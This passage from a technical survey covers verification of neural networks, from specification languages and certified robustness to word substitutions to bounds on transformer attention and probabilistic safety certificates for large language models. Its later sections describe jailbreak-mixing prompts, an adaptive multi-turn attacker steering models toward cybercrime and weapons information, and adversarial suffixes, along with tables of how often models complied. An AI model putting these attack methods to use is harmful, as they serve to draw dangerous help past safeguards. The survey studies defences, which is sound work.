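Elboher and colleagues tested the translation on a classifier of 200 bird species and on a small network that rates credit applicants, and judged the results by hand. The language models, GPT 5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, identified the right object or attribute in 85 to 98 percent of cases and the right operation in 95 to 100 percent. Finding the object in the photograph was much harder. The four settings tested succeeded in 23, 38, 55 and 55 percent of cases, though at least one of them was right in 83 percent. Since a user has to approve the rectangle marking the object anyway, showing the results of all four settings might bring the success rate close to 83 percent. The credit data needed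 no perception model, because each attribute has its own column. The researchers also designed a version for sound recordings but did not implement its detector.

A misplaced rectangle is the most common failure and the easiest to catch. Errors in the meaning of the query are harder to notice because the user approves the location, not the formula. In the example, the formula tests only robustness instead of "classified correctly", although the bird classifier misclassifies about a quarter of unaltered photographs. The language model must also choose from nine operations, such as "remove" or "add noise", and its output has no field for the amount of noise.

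The credit example also changes meaning when translated. "The credit decision should not change for applicants younger than 50" reads like a rule about all such applicants, but the pipeline turns it into a query about varying one applicant's age. Elboher and colleagues say their framework sacrifices neither soundness nor completeness, which is true of the verifier's answer to the query but doesn't extend to the translation. In their evaluation, they don't report how many queries a verifier could settle.

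### Properties in metres

No recogniser is needed when an exact formula connects the human terms to the network's inputs. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) presents a specification language for such cases. The user writes the property in ordinary units and the formula that converts them into network inputs, and a compiler generates the numerical query.

Their example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide in a crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 unit per time step, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. A network reads the current and previous sensor readings, $s_t$ and $s_{t-1}$, and returns a change in sideways velocity, $c_t$. To keep the car on the road, the network must satisfy

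$$|c_t + 2s_t - s_{t-1}| < 1.25 \quad \text{whenever } |s_t| \le 3.25 \text{ and } |s_{t-1}| \le 3.25$$

The number 1.25 comes from the physics. Write $e_t$ for the sensor error and $d_{t+1}$ for the next change in the wind. In this model, the car's next distance from the centre line is

$$p_{t+1} = (c_t + 2s_t - s_{t-1}) - 2e_t + e_{t-1} + d_{t+1}$$

Its size is less than 1.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1 = 3, which is half the width of the road. The next sensor reading is therefore also within 3.25, so the same argument applies at every later step. Daggitt and colleagues wrote the induction proof in Agda, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

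The network takes scaled inputs, $x_0 = (s_t + 4)/8$ and $x_1 = (s_{t-1} + 4)/8$. The compiler turns the specification into two queries for Marabou, both with $x_0$ and $x_1$ between 0.09375 and 0.90625. For the first, Marabou searches for inputs whose output $y_0$ satisfies $16x_0 - 8x_1 + y_0 \le 2.75$. For the second, it searches for inputs that make the same expression 5.25 or more. If Marabou finds no solution to either query, the network has the required property and the car stays on the road. An engineer can check the specification in metres without reading the scaled numbers.

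The compiler can also turn the specification into a training loss, so developers can train for the property they later verify, although training doesn't guarantee that the network will satisfy it. Daggitt and colleagues list other limits. Marabou accepts only linear conditions, the mathematics assumes exact real numbers, and Agda doesn't recheck Marabou's verdict, only that the network file hasn't changed since. CAISAR, a similar language, works with more verifiers, but according to Cordeiro and colleagues, only Vehicle supports converting between human terms and network inputs.

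Daggitt and colleagues also say that Vehicle is currently hard to apply to language or vision, because these fields lack clear criteria of correctness. Even a yes-or-no input causes some trouble, because in the usual encoding, as Cordeiro and colleagues describe it, "yes" is 0, "no" is 1, and the verifier also checks every number in between, such as 0.97, which stands for neither.

### A filter for medical questions

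No formula converts sentences into concepts, so a dialogue system would need a recogniser to do this. Ladner and colleagues report that the safeNLP benchmark still uses boxes in 2026. The following example is an illustration, not a published experiment.

Let $f$ be a small classifier that decides from a message's embedding whether the chatbot should decline to give medical advice. A hospital trains a second small network, $g$, on messages that its doctors have labelled. The specification is

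$$\{x_1 = x_2\} \quad y_1 \leftarrow f(x_1) \,\wedge\, y_2 \leftarrow g(x_2) \quad \{y_2 = \text{medical} \rightarrow y_1 = \text{decline}\}$$

With 128 ReLUs in each network, the query would have 256, slightly fewer than a single ACAS Xu network. Unlike a set of boxes, the specification could cover a question about an illness missing from $f$'s training data, if $g$ recognises the question as medical.

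The property would probably be false as written, because two separately trained networks are likely to disagree somewhere in the embedding space, often at points that don't correspond to any sentence. The designers could require $g$ to score "medical" highest by a wide margin. This would make the property easier to prove, but it would no longer cover messages where the margin is smaller.

A harder problem is that $f$ and $g$ share an encoder. If the encoder places "Where did my period go??" among questions about punctuation, both networks may miss it, and the proof will still be valid. Giving $g$ its own encoder would make its errors more independent, but the two networks would then take different vectors as input. The query would have to include both encoders, with their millions of parameters, to express that the vectors come from the same sentence. This conflict doesn't arise with images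 when both networks are small enough to take the pixels directly as input.

Some dialogue systems apply formally verified rules to facts supplied by an unverified recogniser. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for mental-health chatbots that applies four rules finalised by two clinicians. One rule requires a reply to include a crisis hotline or similar resource if the user is in crisis or the conversation concerns self-harm. An SMT solver proved seven properties of the rules, and a separate program checked all 393,216 valid combinations of the sixteen facts they use. A language model with 70 billion parameters supplies fifteen of those facts by reading the conversation, and no proof covers its answers.

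When the model is uncertain, the filter assumes the more dangerous possibility. This is a sensible way to handle an unreliable recogniser if misses are worse than false alarms, but it leads to more false alarms. Measured against the clinicians' labels, the filter's rate of false crisis alarms was 48.1 percent, compared with 28.4 percent when the same model judged the conversations directly. After Lyu and colleagues revised the rules and the model's instructions, the filter blocked replies to 80 of 500 borderline prompts, up from 30. The new rules accounted for a net 6 of the 50 additional blocks, and the rest came from changes in how the model extracted the facts.

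## Proofs against word changes and proofs about transformers

A specification can also define its input set directly as sentences, which avoids having to work out which sentences lie in a region of embedding space. Its author lists permitted substitutes for each word of a sentence, and the input set consists of every sentence that the substitutions can produce. The set is finite, so a program could in principle run the classifier on every member, but six choices at each of ten positions already give $6^{10}$ = 60,466,176 sentences. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019), the median film review had $10^{31}$ permitted versions.

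### Enclosing every substitution

For each word, their method finds the smallest box that contains the vectors of the word and its substitutes, just as a semantic subspace encloses the embeddings of whole sentences. It then propagates interval bounds through the network, so one calculation covers every combination of substitutions. The embedding gap can still make a proof fail, but the boxes include every sentence on the list. The proof also covers the whole classifier, from words to answer, whereas the safeNLP proofs leave out the encoder.

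Jia and colleagues trained small networks so that interval bounds could prove them robust to word substitutions. On IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, their best network provably classified 74.2 percent of 1,000 test reviews correctly under every permitted substitution. Its accuracy was 75.0 percent under an attack that searched for damaging substitutions, so the bounds missed very few robust reviews. With ordinary training, the same kind of network had 7.9 percent accuracy under attack, and only 0.1 percent of reviews were provably classified correctly. Adding random substitutions to the training data raised these figures only to 35.2 and 0.3 percent. Certified training lowered accuracy on unchanged reviews from 89 to 81 percent. Computing the 1,000 certificates took 5 seconds, while the attack took more than three hours.

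Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, limited the number of changes to $\delta$ words or characters. Separate boxes are too loose for this, because they also contain the sentences in which every word changes. Let $x$ be the vector for the whole sentence and $p_1, \dots, p_M$ the vectors for all versions with one change. The tighter shape is the convex hull of $x$ and the points $x + \delta(p_m - x)$. It contains every version with $\delta$ changes at different positions, because each is an average of $\delta$ corners:

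$$x + \sum_{i=1}^{\delta}(p_{m_i} - x) \;=\; \frac{1}{\delta}\sum_{i=1}^{\delta}\big[x + \delta(p_{m_i} - x)\big]$$

The verifier passes the corners through the first layer and uses intervals from there on.

The next table covers sentences from film reviews with up to three typing errors, each replacing a character with one from a neighbouring key. For the last column, a program tried every permitted version of each sentence, up to 1.4 million for one sentence.

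| Training | Correct on unchanged sentences | Correct under attack | Correct on every version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| Ordinary, with random typing errors added | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
| Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| Certified | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

The adversarially trained network looked slightly more robust under attack than the certified one, but the attack had missed most of the adversarially trained network's failures. The two networks were much closer when the changes were synonyms instead of typing errors (74.6 and 76.5 percent correct on every version). No sentence in the synonym test had more than 5,136 versions, so a computer could try them all.

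### Why a synonym list is a weak model of meaning

Jia and colleagues took up to eight substitutes for each word from a set of word vectors designed to keep opposites apart. They also tried treating a word as interchangeable with its substitutes, their substitutes, and so on. This merged 19,122 of the 50,000 vocabulary words into a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Similarity in meaning is lost over many substitutions, so the specification allows a word to be replaced only by one of its own substitutes. Another 24,389 words had no substitutes, so a proof covers no changes to them.

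Even one step can go wrong, because whether two words are synonyms depends on the sentence. The list that Huang and colleagues used allowed "fails loudly" to become "fails aloud".

Substitution also keeps the number and order of words. It cannot turn "Are you a robot?" into "Am I speaking with a person?", so a proof for the first question doesn't cover the second. It also doesn't cover insertions, deletions and free paraphrases, which make up most of the ways people reword a question. The guarantee holds for every sentence the proof covers, but a chatbot's designers are mostly worried about other sentences.

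### Products, softmax and normalisation

These networks were shallow, and most had no attention, the operation at the centre of a transformer. A transformer reads a text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token $i$ it computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, and attention combines them:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_r e^{s_{ir}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

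The scores $s_{ij}$ measure how well a query matches each key. The middle formula, called softmax, turns them into positive weights that add up to 1.

In an ordinary layer, the network multiplies uncertain numbers by fixed weights. In attention, both factors of $q_i \cdot k_j$ change with the input, and so do both factors of $a_{ij}v_j$. A verifier can still enclose a product $xy$ between planes. If $x \ge l_x$ and $y \ge l_y$, then $(x - l_x)(y - l_y) \ge 0$, which gives

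$$xy \;\ge\; l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y$$

For $x$ and $y$ in [−1, 1], the right-hand side is $-x - y - 1$. It equals the product $xy$ when either number is −1, but when both are 1 it is −3, while the product is 1.

Softmax adds a division in which the same quantities appear above and below the line. Take two tokens with scores in [−1, 1] and values 0 and 1. The output is

$$\frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{s_1 - s_2}}$$

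and since $s_1 - s_2$ lies between −2 and 2, the output lies between 0.119 and 0.881. A verifier that bounds the two parts separately finds a numerator between 0.368 and 2.718 and a denominator between 0.736 and 5.437. Dividing the extremes gives a range of 0.068 to 3.69, although no weighted average of 0 and 1 can exceed 1.

Jia and colleagues avoided this for a single weight by pairing the highest value of its score with the lowest values of the others, which gives exactly 0.119 to 0.881 here. The problem returns when the verifier adds several weights. If both tokens have the value 1, the output is always 1, but adding the separate limits gives 0.238 to 1.762.

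Layer normalisation, another standard part of a transformer, subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. If the bounds allow a standard deviation near zero, the bounds on the result become very wide. Finally, attention makes every token's output depend on every token's input, so a verifier working backwards must track every pair of positions.

### The first transformer verifiers

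*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) extended linear bounds to attention, using planes like the one above and treating division as multiplication by a bounded reciprocal. To avoid tracking all pairs, the method calculates bounds forwards through attention, in terms of the changed words only, and backwards through the other layers. On reduced models this took about 25 seconds, compared with 140 to 180 seconds for going backwards throughout, and gave almost the same bounds.

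The tested classifiers have one to three layers and label short reviews as positive or negative. The specification lets the vector of one word move anywhere within a given distance. The table gives average distances for ten Yelp reviews. The last column gives the distance to the nearest word that changes the answer, which is an upper limit on any provable distance.

| Layers | Proved with intervals | Proved by Shi and colleagues | Nearest word that changes the answer |
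|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

The linear bounds are far better than intervals, but they still lose most of their strength within three layers, even though the true robustness probably changes little. On a second dataset the decline was slower, from 69 to 29 percent of the ceiling. Shi and colleagues also removed the division from layer normalisation to get tighter bounds. They did not try BERT, a widely used pretrained transformer, because they considered it too hard to verify tightly. The embedding gap also applies here, since a small ball around one word's vector may contain no other word.

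Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, used an extended zonotope to prove robustness over distances on average 28 times larger than earlier methods could. They were also the first to prove transformers robust when every word in a long text can change to any of its synonyms. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) highlights two of their techniques. One reduces the number of shared terms in the zonotope, which would otherwise grow quickly. The other adds the constraint that attention weights sum to 1, which removes errors like the range of 0.238 to 1.762 above.

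### Vertex-Softmax

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, solve one step of the problem exactly. Suppose a verifier has an interval for each of $K$ scores, and a number $c_j$ for each token that says how much its value contributes, at worst, to the lead of the correct class. It then needs the minimum of

$$\frac{\sum_j c_j e^{s_j}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

over all scores in their intervals. Earlier verifiers enclosed softmax between simpler functions first and brought in the $c_j$ afterwards, which loses precision.

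If $y$ is one of the exponentials $e^{s_j}$ and the others are held fixed, the expression becomes $(cy + A)/(y + D)$, where $c$ is that token's coefficient and $A$ and $D$ don't depend on $y$. Its slope is $(cD - A)/(y + D)^2$, which never changes sign, so the minimum is at one end of the interval. This holds for every token, so the overall minimum is at one of $2^K$ combinations of endpoints.

The verifier can rule out most of these. The expression is a weighted average of the $c_j$, and raising a token's score pulls the average towards that token's coefficient. At the minimum, tokens with coefficients below the average must therefore have their highest scores, and tokens with coefficients above it their lowest. If the verifier sorts the tokens by increasing coefficient, it only has to find where to switch from highest to lowest scores, which leaves $K + 1$ candidates.

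For three tokens with coefficients 0, 1 and 3 and scores in [−1, 1], the four candidates are:

| Tokens with the highest score | Weighted average |
|---|---|
| None | 1.333 |
| First | 0.426 |
| First and second | 0.658 |
| All | 1.333 |

The exact minimum is 0.426. Bounding each weight separately and adding up would give only 0.254.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also prove that no sound method can get a better bound from the same intervals and coefficients. Any improvement has to use information that the intervals discard. For example, two scores may depend on the same pixel in a way that keeps them from both reaching their worst values at once.

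They tested the method on small image classifiers that split a picture into patches and treat each one as a token. The radius here is on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.02 is about 5 steps out of 255. In the rows with a complete block, the model also has the layers that follow attention in a transformer, and the verifier uses the better of the CROWN bound and the new one.

| Model | Radius | Proved by CROWN | Proved with Vertex-Softmax |
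|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 and 1, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| Digits 0 and 1, 49 tokens | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| All ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| Clothing, complete block of width 32 | 0.02 | 5.6% | 14.0% |
| Clothing, complete block of width 16 | 0.02 | 9.6% | 25.2% |
| Grey CIFAR-10 photographs, complete block of width 32 | 0.01 | 0.4% | 2.6% |

(The digit rows count only images that the model classifies correctly, while the other rows count all images.)

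The large gains are on the easiest task, telling 0 from 1. With a complete block, most images remain unproved, and the models are weak even on unchanged images. The wider clothing model classifies 70.8 percent of these correctly, and the photograph model 34.6 percent. Sorting takes almost no time, but preparing the intervals and coefficients raised the total time for a complete block on digits from 0.11 to 1.13 seconds per image.

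Comparisons with stronger verifiers were mixed. The new method proved 62.5 percent of 24 test cases with a small attention block, taking about 0.03 seconds each, while branch and bound proved 50 percent with a ten-minute limit. On another model at radius 0.03, CROWN with optimised slopes proved 41.0 percent and the new method 33.7 percent. All the models have a single block and no layer normalisation, and none takes text as input.

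*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) and *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) address the same bottleneck. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) is about dividing a large network among processors. This helps when a network doesn't fit in one processor's memory, but the extra memory doesn't tighten loose bounds.

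### How large a transformer anyone has verified

It is unclear which verified transformer is the largest, because researchers simplify different parts of the network and prove results for input regions of very different sizes. A reasonable reference point is the three-layer models of Shi and colleagues, whose dimensions imply about 1.6 million weights, not counting the word vectors. The vision transformers in the verification competition have fewer than 80,000 parameters, and the wider complete block in the Vertex-Softmax experiments has about 8,000 weights. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies BERT-tiny, a small pretrained language model, but its comparison concerns individual attention heads in the first layer, and proving a property of one head does not guarantee the model's answer.

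The largest language models with published sizes have around a trillion parameters, roughly 600,000 times as many as the three-layer models. Even the 30-billion-parameter guard model chosen for *Persona Guardrail* is almost 20,000 times the size of the three-layer models.

A verifier might prove something about a much larger transformer if the region were small enough, but the region could then be too small for the proof to be useful. In the interval results above, the provable distance fell by a factor of more than 300 with each added layer. At that rate, it would be below $10^{-30}$ for a model with 12 layers, far smaller than the rounding errors in the model's own arithmetic.

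These proofs also concern a single decision by a classifier, whereas a chatbot chooses its reply one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Jia and colleagues left open whether intervals could give useful bounds even for translation, which also involves generating text. Sampling methods can handle larger classifiers, as *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) showed for BERT with synonym substitutions, but they give a different kind of certificate.

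### When questions about transformers are undecidable

A verifier for a ReLU network with a fixed number of inputs can always eventually determine whether a property holds. Text, however, has no fixed length. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, cite proofs that verifying transformers is undecidable, meaning that no program can give the right answer for every transformer. The usual way to prove such a result is to design a network that accepts only texts that correctly record a given computer program running until it stops. A verifier that could determine whether the network accepts any text could also determine whether the program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in general.

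This depends on two idealisations, texts of unlimited length and numbers of unlimited precision. Removing either one makes the question decidable.

If texts have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them and a program could try them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{4699}$ texts of 1,000 tokens, so the method is useless in practice.

A transformer that stores numbers in a fixed number of bits can't count without limit. When attention spreads evenly over $n$ tokens, each gets a weight of $1/n$, which rounds to zero when $n$ is large enough. According to Jiang and colleagues, a simple language called B-RASP can express everything that fixed-precision transformers can. B-RASP describes only patterns that a finite automaton can recognise, which is a machine with a fixed set of states that reads a text once. A program can decide whether an automaton accepts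 any text by checking which states the automaton can reach. However, the automaton for a real transformer could be far too large to build.

The practical obstacle to verifying deployed language models is the amount of computation required. Undecidability is not the obstacle, because these models have a maximum length and a fixed precision.

### Verifying transformer programs

Jiang and colleagues verify short programs that stand in for transformers. They write these in C-RASP, a language based on counting, which many transformers can do by averaging over earlier tokens. A program is a list of rules that a computer evaluates at each position of a text. This one accepts texts of correctly nested square brackets:

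```
opened  := number of "[" so far
closed  := number of "]" so far
error   := opened < closed
accept  := (number of errors so far = 0) and (opened = closed)
```

The text "[]][" has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but the program rejects it because the third bracket has no open bracket to close.

Their tool translates such programs into Lustre, a language for control software in which each value can depend on the previous one. A count becomes "the previous count, plus 1 if the condition holds now". Kind 2, an existing checker for Lustre, then uses SMT solvers to look for a proof that covers texts of every length, or for a counterexample. For example, it can prove that two programs accept exactly the same texts. The general problem is undecidable for C-RASP too, so the checker can't always succeed.

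The researchers also built a search procedure that finds programs from 1,000 labelled examples. For nested brackets, the program it found was right on 99.5 percent of the test examples. When they gave the tool a correct program and asked for a simpler equivalent, each failed proof produced a counterexample that guided the next attempt. Within the 300-second limit, the tool found a program and proved it equivalent for 15 of 18 benchmark languages. It succeeded for 11 when it instead had to fit labelled examples while provably staying within a partial specification.

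These proofs cover texts of every length, which none of the robustness proofs do. But the search procedure learns each program from examples rather than extracting it from a trained transformer. A transformer trained on the same examples could behave differently, and the proof would not apply to it. C-RASP also can't express some simple patterns, such as whether the last command in a text was "on" or "off" when any amount of filler can follow it. A dialogue system needs to recognize this kind of pattern to know which of a user's instructions still applies.

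### Approximating a transformer by a weighted automaton

Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, propose starting from the transformer itself. A weighted automaton is a finite automaton with numbers on its transitions, which it uses to assign each text a number, such as a probability. Because their structure is simple, researchers have developed many algorithms for comparing and analysing these automata.

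The first step rewrites attention as a calculation that processes one token at a time. For a fixed query $q$, it keeps only two running totals, $\sum v_i e^{q \cdot k_i}$ and $\sum e^{q \cdot k_i}$, and divides the first by the second at the end. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) had already treated transformers as recurrent networks, which also process text one token at a time, to verify their robustness.

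The second step makes a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending. Each entry is the model's output for the two joined. If the full, infinite table has rank $r$, meaning that all its other rows are weighted sums of $r$ independent rows, then a weighted automaton with $r$ states computes the model's output exactly. Otherwise, singular value decomposition gives an approximation, with an error that depends on how much of the table it leaves out.

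The first step has two problems. The query comes from the last token, so the running totals can't start until the whole text is known, and the calculation has to begin again for each new token. The published formula also divides twice. For two tokens with scores of 0 and values of 0 and 1, it gives 0.25, while attention gives 0.5. Dropping the second division corrects the formula. Neither problem affects the second step, which needs only the model's outputs and could take them directly from the transformer.

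The table's size is a more serious obstacle. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and beginnings and endings of up to three tokens, it has about $10^{14}$ rows and as many columns. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this exponential growth with length has kept them from trying the method on a real transformer, and their analysis covers only a single layer of attention.

They also describe a test of whether a model's outputs follow nearly the same distribution as a known automaton. The test needs only samples, so it could be used on a model whose weights are secret. As stated, it must accept every model closer than a chosen distance and reject every model further away, but no finite sample can achieve this for models arbitrarily close to that distance. Setting the threshold for acceptance below the threshold for rejection would avoid this problem, but the test would still need trillions of samples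 for texts of up to three tokens.

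## Probabilistic certificates for large language models

Worst-case proofs about transformers still concern small models, such as the image classifiers that Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi verified. For models with billions of parameters, researchers usually settle for a probabilistic certificate, a bound on a failure rate that is computed from random samples and holds with a stated confidence.

### No failures in a thousand samples

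If a chatbot handles 1,000 independently drawn prompts without a failure, the same calculation as for the 3,000 wordings of the robot question limits its failure rate, with 95 percent confidence, to

$$1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.0030$$

or 0.30 percent. This is compatible with about 3,000 failures in a million conversations. For $n$ samples without a failure the limit is roughly $3/n$, so a limit of one failure in a million takes about three million samples.

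The Clopper–Pearson method extends this to samples that contain failures. Its upper limit after $k$ failures is the failure rate at which the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer failures is 5 percent. Researchers often report a lower limit as well and allow 2.5 percent for each side, which raises the upper limit in the example to 0.37 percent. The same calculation applies to any measured rate, including the soundness rates that developers report for programs that check a chatbot's answers.

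The bound applies only to prompts drawn from the same source as the test prompts. If one strange wording always makes the chatbot fail but appears in only one prompt in a million, the tester will almost certainly miss it, and the bound will still be correct. A user who discovers the wording can send it every time and get a failure rate of 100 percent.

Testers can include attacks in the source, but the certificate then applies to those attacks in those proportions. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) certifies models that judge other models' responses. It allows any mixture of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and ordinary conversations. If the prompts, the model that writes the responses or its sampling settings change, testers must recompute the certificate on newly labelled data.

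### Certificates over prompt distributions

*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to measure social bias. The test starts with a pair of prompts that differ only in a person's gender or race. A program draws a random prefix, puts it in front of both prompts and sends them to the model separately. A detector then decides whether the two responses show bias. Repeating this with fifty prefixes gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the probability that a pair of responses is unbiased.

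The prefixes come from one of three sources. The first produces random tokens. The second takes a well-known jailbreak, mixes in instructions from other jailbreaks and occasionally replaces a token. The third adds random noise to the jailbreak's embedding, which requires access to the model's internals. The table gives average intervals over 250 prompt pairs about gender and professions. The second column shows the result of a conventional test with the original jailbreak.

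| Model | Unbiased with the original jailbreak | Interval, random tokens | Interval, mixed jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 41.0% | 92–100% | 22–42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.2% | 92–100% | 44–67% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 74.1% | 92–100% | 60–83% |
| GPT-4 | 99.9% | 92–100% | 80–96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8% | 93–100% | 92–100% |

The GPT-4 result is the best argument for sampling prompts from a distribution. GPT-4 resisted the original jailbreak almost perfectly, so a test using only that prompt would have missed its weakness to variations.

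In the column for random tokens, all five models get nearly the best interval that 50 samples allow, which is 93 to 100 percent. Random sequences include every possible jailbreak of the same length, but each has a tiny probability. A certificate can therefore apply to a distribution that contains all these attacks and still give no protection against any of them. Chaudhary and colleagues present their certificates as describing average behaviour, not the worst case.

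The certificate also depends on the detector, because the interval bounds how often the detector reports no bias. The detector agreed with human judges in 76 percent of cases on the gender prompts, and it counts refusals as unbiased.

An average over prompts can hide large differences between them. In *Lumos* (2025), the certified probability of a safe response from Qwen3-4B under jailbreaks averages between 52 and 76 percent over ten prompts. For seven of those prompts the lower bound is at least 54 percent, and for the other three the upper bound is 21 percent.

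### Whole conversations

A safety guarantee for each turn weakens quickly over a conversation. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* that if every turn stays safe with a probability of at least 95 percent, whatever came before, the guaranteed probability that the whole conversation stays safe is only 60 percent for 10 turns and 36 percent for 20. A guarantee of 90 percent over 20 turns would need about 99.5 percent per turn.

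Liu and colleagues propose two improvements, but neither seems to help. One replaces the per-turn bound with $\beta$ when $\beta$ is larger, where $\beta$ is the probability that a turn stays safe and also keeps most of its distance from unsafe states. But $\beta$ can never be larger, because every turn that meets both conditions also meets the first.

The other improvement groups the states of a conversation into clusters. In the paper's example, a turn has at least a 98 percent chance of being safe and staying in its cluster, and a move to another cluster has at least a 70 percent chance of being safe. For twenty turns with three moves, this gives a lower bound of 24 percent on the probability that the whole conversation is safe, compared with 12 percent from a per-turn bound of 90 percent. But if the 98 percent figure holds from every state, as the paper's definition requires, then every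 turn has at least a 98 percent chance of being safe, and multiplying over twenty turns gives a higher bound of 67 percent. The formal guarantee also covers only small edits to a reference message, up to five characters in the main experiments.

Sampling whole conversations avoids the multiplication. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* for 68 harmful goals involving cybercrime and chemical or biological weapons. For each goal, they generated 100 related but less harmful questions and linked those with similar embeddings. A random walk along the links produced a conversation, and GPT-4o judged whether any response revealed the harmful information.

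One of their distributions imitates an attacker who adapts. The program tends to pick a question closer to the harmful goal after the model answers, and one further from it after the model refuses. Questions within a conversation depend on the model's replies, but separate conversations are still independent samples, so the Clopper–Pearson method remains valid, though the resulting bound applies only to this attacker.

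The next table gives the median interval for the 40 cybercrime goals, from 50 conversations for each goal and distribution. The middle column uses random questions, a fifth of which are meant to start with a jailbreak.

| Model | Harmful response, random questions with jailbreaks | Harmful response, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7% | 0–7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3–21% | 20–47% |
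| gpt-oss-120b | 9–31% | 32–61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37–66% | 39–68% |
| Mistral Large | 65–89% | 57–83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72–94% | 54–81% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current ones, but the contrast between the columns is probably more durable. Jailbreaks worked best on the weakest models, while adaptive questioning was more effective against Claude Sonnet 4 and gpt-oss-120b. Models also often refused a question asked on its own but answered it after several harmless ones. For Claude Sonnet 4, the certified lower bound exceeded the failure rate in single-question tests by more than five percentage points in 95 of 160 cybercrime specifications.

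### Voting over altered copies

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee against an adversary who makes limited changes to a given text. A program can make many copies of the message, hide each word of each copy with probability $h$, classify the copies and return the most common class.

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a random copy of message $x$ gets the correct class. An attacker replaces $d$ of its words to produce $x'$. With probability $h^d$, all the replaced words are hidden, and the copies of $x$ and $x'$ then look the same. The attack can therefore only matter in the remaining cases:

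$$p(x') \;\ge\; p(x) - (1 - h^d)$$

If the right-hand side is above one half, the vote cannot change. With $h = 0.9$ and $p(x) = 0.9$, this holds for up to four replaced words. For images, the usual method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the class cannot change within a radius of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Since nobody can compute $p(x)$ exactly, a program estimates a lower bound from samples, and the certificate holds with the confidence of that estimate.

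The formula works only if most of the text is hidden. With $h = 0.5$, even a unanimous vote does not protect against a single replaced word. At $h = 0.9$, a film review of 200 words would keep about 20 of them, which may be enough to tell praise from criticism. At the same setting, 66 percent of the copies of the four-word question "Are you a robot?" would be blank, so the vote would always return whatever class the classifier gives to a blank message. SAFER, the method that Ye and colleagues applied to BERT, replaces words with random synonyms instead of hiding them. This preserves more of the meaning but protects only against synonym substitutions.

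The number of model calls is the other obstacle. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) used smoothing to detect harmful prompts, with a million altered copies and 99 percent confidence for each prompt. The full set of experiments, with 50 prompts per configuration, took about two weeks on eight NVIDIA H800 processors. The vote also has to run for every message after deployment. *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) objects that smoothing takes orders of magnitude more computation per response and that its guarantee applies to the smoothed model, not the original.

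### Erasing words and checking again

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents a certificate for a filter that checks messages before they reach the model. It addresses attacks that add a string of tokens, often gibberish, to a harmful request so that the model complies. The procedure, erase-and-check, runs the filter on the full message, then on the message without its last token, without its last two, and so on until it has removed $d$ tokens. If the filter flags any version, the procedure flags the message.

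The proof is short. Let $P$ be a request and $\alpha$ an added ending of at most $d$ tokens. One of the shortened versions of $P + \alpha$ is exactly $P$. If the filter flags $P$, the procedure must flag $P + \alpha$, whatever $\alpha$ is. For a filter that is itself random, or for requests drawn from a distribution $H$, the theorem reads:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P \sim H}[\text{erase-and-check}(P + \alpha)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{P \sim H}[\text{filter}(P)] \quad \text{for all } |\alpha| \le d$$

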